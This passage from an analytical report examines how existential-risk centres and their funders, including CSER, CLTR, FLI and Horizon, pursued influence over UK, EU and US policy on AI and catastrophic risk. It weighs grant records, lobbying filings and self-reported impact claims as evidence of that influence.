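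"General support" lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so the best guide to what a donor funded is the recipient's work. CLTR and the parliamentary group aimed almost all their work at government. Between 2021 and 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $5.7 million for CLTR, a Whitehall think tank, excluding pledges to match other donations. That was roughly twelve times the amount it recommended for CSER, an academic centre, which was about $462,000 including a joint project and a related Cambridge programme on AI.

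FLI became far wealthier in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large holding of a token called Shiba Inu. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks non-profits, values the gift at $665.8 million, while BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that FLI sold the tokens for about $500 million. The first figure may be the tokens' value when he gave them. Buterin said he had expected FLI to raise no more than $25 million from the tokens.

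The gift gave FLI an endowment large enough to free it from having to please donors, including Buterin. In 2024 FLI spent about $17 million and raised only $85,000 from individuals and new donors, according to an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. In March 2026 Buterin complained that FLI had moved from a broad agenda on existential risk to political advocacy about AI, but he had no say in its decisions and no further instalment to withhold. FLI's five directors, including Tallinn, oversee its positions and answer to no members or voters.

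### Names, patrons and insiders

Officials who need an expert on an unfamiliar danger at short notice often rely on a university's name. Cambridge openly lent its name to CSER, which, according to the university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, aims to steer a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation towards making powerful technologies safe. Donors paid for the researchers, and the university gave them a standing that a new charity would have taken years to earn.

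Well-placed patrons could take part in policymaking as well as provide access to it. Martin Rees proposed a House of Lords inquiry and then served on it. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, linked CSER to both the Lords and NTI. Tallinn founded and funded centres, and also sat on the EU's and UN's expert groups on AI and on the Estonian president's academic advisory board. He is a former investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*.

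CLTR relied on the Whitehall experience of people such as its co-founder Sophie Dannreuther rather than on a university's name. Former civil servants know when a strategy is still open to comment, who is drafting it and how short a submission has to be. This knowledge was probably more useful than academic prestige for the narrow, technical changes that CLTR sought, although Rees and Cambridge probably mattered more for getting the subject onto an agenda.

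Access also helps centres raise money. In *Support us*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) told potential donors that its strategies were "having policy impact" and gave the Pope's encyclical on climate change as an example. A centre that raises money this way has an incentive to overstate its influence.

### What FLI declared as lobbying

FLI's advocacy is better documented than that of the university centres because FLI registered as a lobbyist. It declared spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Its entry in the EU transparency register listed six people doing the equivalent of 3.25 full-time jobs. Since September 2021 the EU has not required non-commercial organisations to give a lobbying budget, so FLI volunteered the spending figure.

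FLI joined the German parliament's lobby register in January 2022. The Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) lists FLI's declared aim for the AI Act as regulating general-purpose AI models, which FLI had been asking for in Brussels since 2021.

In the United States, FLI's lobbying filings totalled about $450,000 by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. It used the law firm Dentons US. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four lobbyists, including a former staff assistant to two senators and a former special assistant to the transportation secretary. FLI was hiring people with the kind of government experience that CLTR's founders already had.

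These sums are small compared with the rest of FLI's budget. The EU figure was about 3 per cent of its 2024 spending. In 2025 FLI's total spending rose to $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to the latest version of its *Finances*. A film or a grant to an allied group may affect policy more than a meeting does, but the lobbying totals are a poor measure of either.

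FLI also funds The Future Society, a separate group that is itself on the EU register. According to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, FLI gave it €365,000 in 2023, about 18 per cent of the group's budget. SFF's list shows FLI giving the same group $365,000 in the second half of that year. If this was a single grant, one of the two figures is in the wrong currency.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

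Donors can also pay for staff who work inside a legislature. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in about 2022, recruits people with expertise in AI and biotechnology, trains them in policy work and helps them find placements. The recruits spend one or two years in a Senate office, a congressional committee, a federal department or a think tank, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Horizon is separate from the six research centres, but Open Philanthropy was its first funder.

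In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Bordelon's *Billionaire-backed Horizon AI fellowship network embeds advisers across US government* described a network pushing lawmakers to put existential risk first. Critics feared that this would draw attention away from bias, privacy and job losses, and that leading AI companies with ties to the network would benefit. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI.

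Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals. He said it did not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that its fellows held a range of views.

His reply answers only part of the criticism. A programme does not need to select for certain beliefs if most applicants already hold them, and a donor who pays for experts on AI and biotechnology chooses which subjects Congress hears more about. However, fellows work for politicians, who can ignore their advice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has also placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Without someone who understands AI, an office may depend on industry lobbyists to explain it.

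The criticism has continued. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon fellows had sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists, many of whom support controls on exporting advanced chips to China. But defence officials wanted those controls for their own reasons, so a fellow's presence is weak evidence that the fellow caused them. Horizon has kept growing, and by July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

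### Who decides which risks count?

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. They called the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" because that view treats a vast, technologically advanced future as what humanity stands to lose.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, so a researcher has to decide what that potential is before deciding which risks count. Someone who thinks humanity should spread across the galaxy might regard a peaceful society that never left Earth as an existential catastrophe, even though many people would be happy to live in it. The definition therefore depends on a value judgement, but it sounds like a technical term when researchers present it to a minister.

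Funding can entrench such a view, because people who reject it have fewer places to apply for money. In a post accompanying the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that senior scholars had privately worried that criticising central figures would cost them grants. They did not know whether the fear was justified, but it could keep people quiet even if it was not.

High stakes make errors more dangerous, because officials who believe that a measure will save humanity may accept surveillance or emergency powers they would otherwise refuse. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to treat how humanity might die out and what its future should be like as separate questions. They also called for established methods of risk assessment, a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

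Grant records strengthen their case. Tallinn gave $1 million to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge in 2021 and $3.2 million to the team that became METR, the successor to ARC Evals, in 2023. He was also funding CLTR in this period. An official who consulted all three might have thought their opinions were independent. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in SFF's 2026 round, so two of the field's largest funders now use the same selection process for some of their grants.

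### The centres' defence

Defenders can point out that other policy fields work similarly. Airport companies and an airline trade body, also unelected, help pay for the parliamentary group on aviation. If the centres had refused private money, governments would have heard more from the companies building AI and less from anyone else. This is a good argument against singling out the centres, but it does not make the arrangement democratic. Aviation has well-funded opponents with their own experts, while someone who wanted to study extinction without accepting the donors' outlook had fewer alternatives.

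The donors have also opposed some of the industry's interests. FLI takes no money from companies trying to build AGI, and it lobbied for duties that those companies resisted. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz gave almost $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. But the donors had helped build the industry that their grantees wanted governments to restrain. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI.

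They also funded research on present harms, but only in small amounts. In 2024, Tallinn funded $51 million in grants, of which $75,000 went to a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

Concern about catastrophic AI has also spread well beyond the original group, to the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Declaration. Donors contributed to this by funding a programme for journalists who cover AI and the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement. But their funding cannot explain all of the spread. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly warned about extinction in 2023, the year before Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded.

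Wider concern about AI does not mean that the public accepts the philosophy Cremer and Kemp criticised, but governments have not needed to accept it. The Lords committee rejected CSER's narrow definition of extreme risk, and the Bletchley Declaration did not mention existential risk. The legitimacy objection therefore applies more strongly to the field's choice of research and spokespeople than to the policies governments adopted.

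### What disclosure can settle

Grant lists and lobby registers can show who funded an organisation, how much it says it spent and which laws it wanted to change. They show that FLI tried to influence the AI Act, and that the backers of CSER, CLTR and the parliamentary group overlapped.

The EU's records are incomplete, however. Organisations supply most of the data themselves and face weak penalties for errors, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025). Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish the minutes, but members of the European Parliament may still meet unregistered ones (Transparency International EU, 2026). The Commission's stricter rules came after negotiators had settled the AI Act. The UK's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so in-house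 staff at a think tank such as CLTR do not have to appear on it.

Even with better registers, researchers could not tell whether a meeting changed an official's mind without dated drafts, internal correspondence and the recollections of people who did not work for the lobbyist. It would be easier to learn how much of each general-support grant the centres spent on research and how much on trying to influence governments, because they could publish those figures themselves.

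## Testing the claims of influence

Grant lists and lobby registers show what the centres tried to do. As evidence of success, the centres and their supporters have mostly cited testimonials and records of their own activity. One group, the APPG for Future Generations, also gave numerical estimates of its share of the credit.

### Cambridge's submission to the research assessment

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) helps decide how much public research money each UK university receives. Universities earn part of their score by showing that their research changed something outside academia. In 2021 the University of Cambridge used CSER as an example of such change in its philosophy submission. It wrote that the centre's "research and lobbying activity" had led governments around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and to introduce measures against it. The table lists the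 main claims behind that statement.

| Claim | Type | Evidence listed | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER created the APPG for Future Generations | Effect | Testimonial from the group's coordinator | The group's staff gave CSER credit |
| CSER's work led to Lord Bird's campaign and bill | Effect | Testimonial from the group's co-chair | Why Bird says he started |
| "Significant influence" on the EU's AI White Paper | Effect | Copy of CSER's advice | CSER sent advice |
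| CSER inspired Finland to commission a report | Effect | Testimonial from a professor in Tampere | One outsider's opinion |
| CSER's chair encouraged the Pope to speak about climate change, and a report he co-wrote informed an encyclical | Effect | The encyclical | What the Pope wrote |
| A CSER report changed how OpenAI publishes research | Effect | Testimonial from the Partnership on AI | One outsider's opinion |
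| Official reports cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Use | Copies of the reports | Their writers knew of the work |
| CSER contributed to UN talks on weapons | Activity | Final report of a UN meeting | CSER probably attended |
| CSER attended policy events at Ditchley Park and Wilton Park | Activity | Web pages about the events | The events took place |

Six of the nine claims describe an effect, and four of those six depend on a testimonial. A testimonial is strongest when its writer made the decision in question, so Bird's is the best of the four. He confirmed that his campaign would not have started without CSER. He was well placed to know this, although he also co-chaired a group that CSER supported. His testimonial explains only why the campaign began, and the bill never became law.

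The coordinator wrote that without CSER's research the APPG "would not exist". The group's paid staff arrived in 2019, so a coordinator from among them would probably have known about its 2017 founding only at second hand. Cambridge also counted as CSER research the students' paper that proposed the group, noting that its lead author was a CSER affiliate and that CSER staff had supervised it.

The claim about OpenAI has a similar weakness. In early 2019 the company delayed publishing some results, and Cambridge said this followed CSER's recommendation. The supporting testimonial came from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that later worked with CSER on rules for publication. Testimony from someone who took part in OpenAI's decision would have been stronger evidence.

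The economist Partha Dasgupta, chair of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), spoke to Pope Francis after a Vatican workshop in May 2014. The university claimed only that the resulting report "partly informed" the Pope's 2015 encyclical. But an economist of Dasgupta's standing might have had the same conversation without chairing CSER.

The rules of the exercise encourage this kind of account. Universities have about 750 words to describe the impact and must list sources "to corroborate" it, but they do not have to mention who else wanted the same change or consider what would have happened anyway. The University of Cambridge's public summary keeps the claim that CSER's work "has led" governments to act, but leaves out the evidence and the word "lobbying".

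### What CSER counted as policy engagement

In July 2021, CSER published *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes. They adopted the REF's definition of impact, which covers almost any effect or benefit outside academia, and told researchers that impact did not require a change in the law. Creating a bill could count, and so could getting a topic onto a technology company's agenda or gaining a new skill, which a researcher can do even if no official reads the advice.

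The study drew on a survey of nine CSER researchers, interviews with six and a focus group with 26. It also included interviews with a policymaker and a specialist in connecting scientists with officials, both affiliated to CSER. Its six case studies explain how to submit evidence, set up a parliamentary group or advise the Cabinet Office, but mostly leave out how officials responded. The case study on biological weapons, for example, describes how researchers held a workshop, sent a report to the convention and turned it into articles, but does not report whether any government changed its position.

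Rios Rojas and colleagues listed 51 organisations that CSER had worked with, 12 of them in or around the UK government and Parliament. They counted each organisation once, so a single conversation carried as much weight as a long project, and they warned that the totals did not reflect the amount of work. They also listed the establishment of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, as an achievement, but did not explain what CSER contributed to it.

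The guide is franker about these problems than the university's submission. It acknowledges that officials may never use a researcher's advice and that credit can be hard to trace. It suggests asking what would have happened without the researcher's involvement and obtaining the "action notes" that officials write after a meeting.

They also recommended adding a column for "latest status/final outcome" to the spreadsheet in which CSER recorded its policy work. The centre had apparently been recording its engagements without systematically recording their results. A list of successes doesn't show how often advice fails. Readers would judge five traceable changes differently if CSER had advised officials 100 times than if it had advised them ten times.

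### The parliamentary group's scores

The APPG for Future Generations went further than CSER by estimating its own influence. In October 2021, Brian and Hilton rated the impact of each policy change as low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advanced the group's long-term goals. They also gave each change percentage scores for attribution and counterfactual influence. Hilton revised the scores in December 2025.

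| Policy change | Date of scores | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to review the UK risk assessment | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| That promise and the Lords committee together | 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Plans for a Scottish commissioner | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Plans for a Scottish commissioner | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

Attribution divides 100 per cent of the credit for a body of work among everyone who did it, so when Hilton gave more credit to others, he had to give less to the APPG. CLTR had pressed the government to adopt the recommendations on risk, and other organisations had kept up the pressure in Scotland. The earlier Scottish score may still have been reasonable for the work needed to obtain a promise, but by 2025 Hilton was also counting the work of trying to get it kept.

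Counterfactual shares of credit can add up to more than 100 per cent. Hilton gives the example of a change that needs ten steps, each taken by a different organisation. The change would not have happened if any organisation had failed to act, so each can claim 100 per cent of the credit, for a total of 1,000 per cent. A donor who funded all ten and added up their claims would think it had paid for ten changes instead of one. Such overcounting is a risk in this field because the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the APPG, CLTR and CSER.

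Multiplying the two percentages, which Hilton does not do, would also be a mistake. The counterfactual score already estimates the difference an organisation made, so reducing it by the organisation's share of the work discounts its contribution twice. For the UK risk work, 50 per cent of 67 per cent is about 34 per cent, but this should not be read as the share of the change that the group caused. If an organisation did 5 per cent of the work on a change that would certainly have failed without it, multiplying would give 5 per cent, even though the whole change depended on that organisation.

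Scotland still has no commissioner, so the 95 per cent can refer only to the promise of one and the debate that followed. Together, the revised scores mean that the group very probably caused something that has so far achieved little, which is why the impact rating matters. The 95 per cent also overstates the secretariat's role, because in 2021 Brian and Hilton gave much of the credit to Philippa Whitford, an MP in the party that governed Scotland, and counted her work as the APPG's.

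The researchers were unusually open about their reasoning on the risk assessment. Before writing their paper on the subject, they would have put the chance of a government review happening without their influence at under 10 per cent. They raised it to about a third because their easy success suggested that officials might already have been planning one. This was a sensible correction, but someone else could have raised the estimate to two thirds based on the same events.

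Better evidence came from officials. Cabinet Office staff told the group by email in November 2020 that they would review the method, four months before the government said so publicly. The deputy national security adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. These messages show that officials knew the work and probably used it, but not that the review would have been different without it.

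Self-scoring is weak evidence because the people who assign the credit also benefit from it. Brian and Hilton, who were reporting partly to funders, calculated that the group achieved a "key policy win" for roughly every £35,000 it spent. Four years later, Hilton rated one of that year's two wins as low-impact. His revised scores are more believable because he had left the group, but they are still one person's estimates. Officials and rival campaigners could have made estimates independently, and the spread between them would have shown how uncertain the numbers were.

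The group sometimes declined credit. Brian and Hilton called its role in the UN's proposals on future generations "negligible", although its staff had spoken to the UN a few months earlier. Before the 2019 election, FHI and CSER researchers sent a letter to party leaders and manifesto drafters. In an earlier report, *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, Hilton, writing under the forum name weeatquince (2020), said there was no evidence that the letter had influenced any manifesto.

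Claims can also become stronger as other people repeat them. In the 2020 report, Hilton wrote that the APPG, working with Martin Rees and 16 other members, had led the House of Lords to commit to setting up a committee on risk. Giving What We Can, which had collected donations for the group, later wrote that the APPG "created" the committee, though only the Lords could do that. A donor who read both might mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence.

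A more useful benchmark appears in the 2020 report, where Hilton, citing 2013 research by Benton and Russell, wrote that governments implement about 40 per cent of select committees' recommendations. The government accepted 30 per cent of the risk committee's recommendations outright and most of the others in principle. Accepting a recommendation is different from implementing it, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a committee with no connection to CSER might have done about as well.

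### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account of influence in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on three largely separate streams of activity. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections or changes in public mood alter what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a crisis or political change makes action temporarily possible. "Policy entrepreneurs", who invest time and reputation in an idea, then try to attach it to the problem before attention moves elsewhere.

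On this account, a centre can have a lot of influence without causing the crisis or persuading the public. It needs a usable proposal ready and someone who can get it to the right official. Some policy windows are predictable, such as those opened by a treaty's review conference or the negotiation of a new law.

Covid-19 created an opportunity in the UK that the centres had not been able to create themselves, and they were only partly ready for it. The Oxford groups had made broad requests in 2014 and 2017, but *Future Proof*, which contained the detailed British plan, came out three months after the government had promised to review its risk assessment. In the 2020 report, weeatquince described the APPG's campaign on risk management as a response to Covid. For the most part, the British groups worked quickly once the opportunity arose.

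The policy window during Covid was not enough to secure a chief risk officer with power over departments. Covid had made the problem obvious, but it had not made departments any more willing to give up control, and that willingness is part of what Kingdon calls the politics stream.

The centres were better prepared for ChatGPT, at least in Brussels. CSER and FLI had asked for rules on general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT's release. The AI Act was already under negotiation, so ChatGPT expanded an opportunity that the Commission had created by proposing the law.

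In the UK, ministers announced money for a taskforce a month before researchers from the centres and the AI companies published their plan for testing dangerous models. But the plan described tests that companies had already begun, so it was close to ready when ministers made the announcement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closest to creating an opportunity for policy change with its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But the letter would probably have had far less attention six months earlier, before millions of people had used ChatGPT. FLI's films about autonomous weapons are a harder test of its influence, because FLI was trying to interest governments in a disaster that had not happened. The governments that opposed a treaty did not change their position.

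Kingdon's account therefore describes the centres better as suppliers of proposals than as the cause of official interest. It is less useful as a test of influence. Analysts usually identify a policy window after a reform has passed, so almost any reform that follows a crisis can seem to fit. The account also does not show whether another group would have offered a similar proposal. Researchers would learn more by comparing governments that went through the same crisis but had different amounts of contact with the centres.

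### The American law

The United States offers a partial comparison. In June 2022 the senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. They defined such a risk as one that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". An EA Forum post, *Does anyone have any idea of how politically feasible it is*, summarises what the bill required. Officials would have to:

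- assess threats over the next 30 years, with expert estimates of how likely each one was
- check whether the government could keep working during a catastrophe
- plan how to meet people's basic needs if much of the country's infrastructure had failed
- test the plan in a national exercise

The 30-year period was far longer than the five years the UK adopted for some of its risks. The separate bill died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but Congress included a revised version in its annual defence act, which became law that December. A commenter pointed out to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research and advocacy group for Spanish-speaking countries, that the revised version gave responsibility to the secretary of homeland security instead of the president. The law covers threats from "emerging technologies" without naming AI.

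The bill's sponsors based part of their case on Covid-19. Portman said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* that the pandemic had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon" for which the country was not ready. Other organisations also promoted the bill, including the Federation of American Scientists in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, and an article in Breaking Defense argued for it.

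The evidence of FLI's involvement is indirect. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that the fund's filings listed both the Senate and House bills. One of its four listed lobbyists had worked on secondment at the Senate committee that approved the bill. CNAS's *Jared Brown*, an undated profile from an American security think tank, describes Brown as FLI's director of US and international policy and president of the "Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk".

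The two names contain the same words in a different order, so they almost certainly refer to one organisation. If so, someone who held a senior post at FLI also led a group that lobbied on the bill, though perhaps not at the same time. Brown also knew the subject from working in government, where he had analysed emergency management for Congress's research service before he advised FLI and GCRI, a small American research institute on catastrophic risk.

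These lobbying filings are in some ways better evidence than Cambridge's testimonials, because they are required by law and name particular bills. But the record does not give the fund's position, the changes it asked for or the staff it met. Brown's two jobs make it likely that the fund supported the bill, but they do not show that Portman and Peters needed its help.

People connected with the centres played a clearer part after the law passed. Donors brought together by Founders Pledge gave $550,000 to Global Shield, an advocacy group that works on global catastrophic risk. One of its founders, Rumtin Sepasspour, is a CSER research affiliate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In September 2024 Global Shield held a meeting on implementing the law, attended by members of Congress and representatives of the federal emergency agency and the research institute RAND.

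RAND published its assessment after that meeting, and the homeland security department based its own report to Congress on it, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. The original bill would have given officials a year to report, and the assessment appeared more than 20 months after the law passed. RAND was preparing an assessment that the law required, so its publication soon after the meeting is weak evidence that the meeting made a difference, though Global Shield may have helped to keep the work moving.

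### Comparing the cases

The next table puts the main cases side by side. The first seven columns describe the case and what came out of it, whoever was responsible. The last rates the evidence that the centres or their close allies made a difference:

- "Weak" means that they took part and the result resembled something they wanted.
- "Moderate" means that dates, drafts or an official's account also point to them.
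- "Strong" means that a person who made the decision credits them, or that other explanations are unlikely.

| Case | Attention | Text | Institution | Money | Law | Durability | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy briefs, 2014–17 | Some | Chapter in an official report | None | None traced | None | One-off publications | Weak |
| APPG and Bird's bill | Over 100 members | Draft bills | The group itself | Private only | None | Group lapsed in 2024, returned in 2025 | Strong for the group and campaign |
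| Scottish commissioner | High in the governing party | Manifesto promise | None | None traced | None | Stalled | Moderate for the promise |
| Lords risk committee | High | Report and government reply | Temporary committee | Staff costs | None | Ended as planned | Moderate for the subject, weak for the advice |
| UK risk planning | High after Covid | New strategies and a longer assessment | Expert panels | Separate grants | None | Continuing in 2026 | Moderate for the 2021 review, weak for the rest |
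| EU rules on general-purpose AI | High after ChatGPT | Code of practice | AI Office | None traced | Yes | Fines possible since August 2026 | Moderate |
| UN summit and AI panel | High | Pact and Declaration | Panel and Dialogue | None traced | None | Review of the Declaration due from 2028 | Weak |
| Biological weapons | Mostly specialists | Draft report | One extra post | None traced | No new rule | Uncertain | Weak |
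| Autonomous weapons | High | UN resolutions | Expert group with a new task | None traced | None | Two-year mandate | Weak |
| UK AI testing | Very high | Bletchley Declaration | AI Security Institute | £100 million | None | Continuing in 2026 | Moderate for the method, weak for the money |
| US catastrophic-risk law | Modest | Risk assessment | None traced | None traced | Yes | Assessment published | Weak |

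The evidence of influence is strongest for the least consequential results. Students and CSER clearly helped to start a parliamentary group, but it had no formal powers. The £100 million for AI is the largest sum in the table, and the centres had no clear part in securing it. Scale partly explains this pattern. The few participants in a small project can usually say who did what, but a large government decision involves many departments, companies and campaigners, and most of their discussions are private.

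A weak rating can therefore mean either that the centres had little influence or that their influence left few traces. Ord's conversations with UN staff may have changed how some of them thought about catastrophe, even if no published report shows it. By contrast, FLI's priorities and the final AI Act are both easy to document, so FLI's influence may look greater than that of an official who noticed the same gap but never wrote publicly about it.

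The table also leaves out most failures. It covers episodes that the centres, their critics or journalists considered worth recording, and CSER's spreadsheet did not systematically track outcomes. Nobody can use these cases to calculate a success rate or judge whether the centres did better than other groups of similar size.
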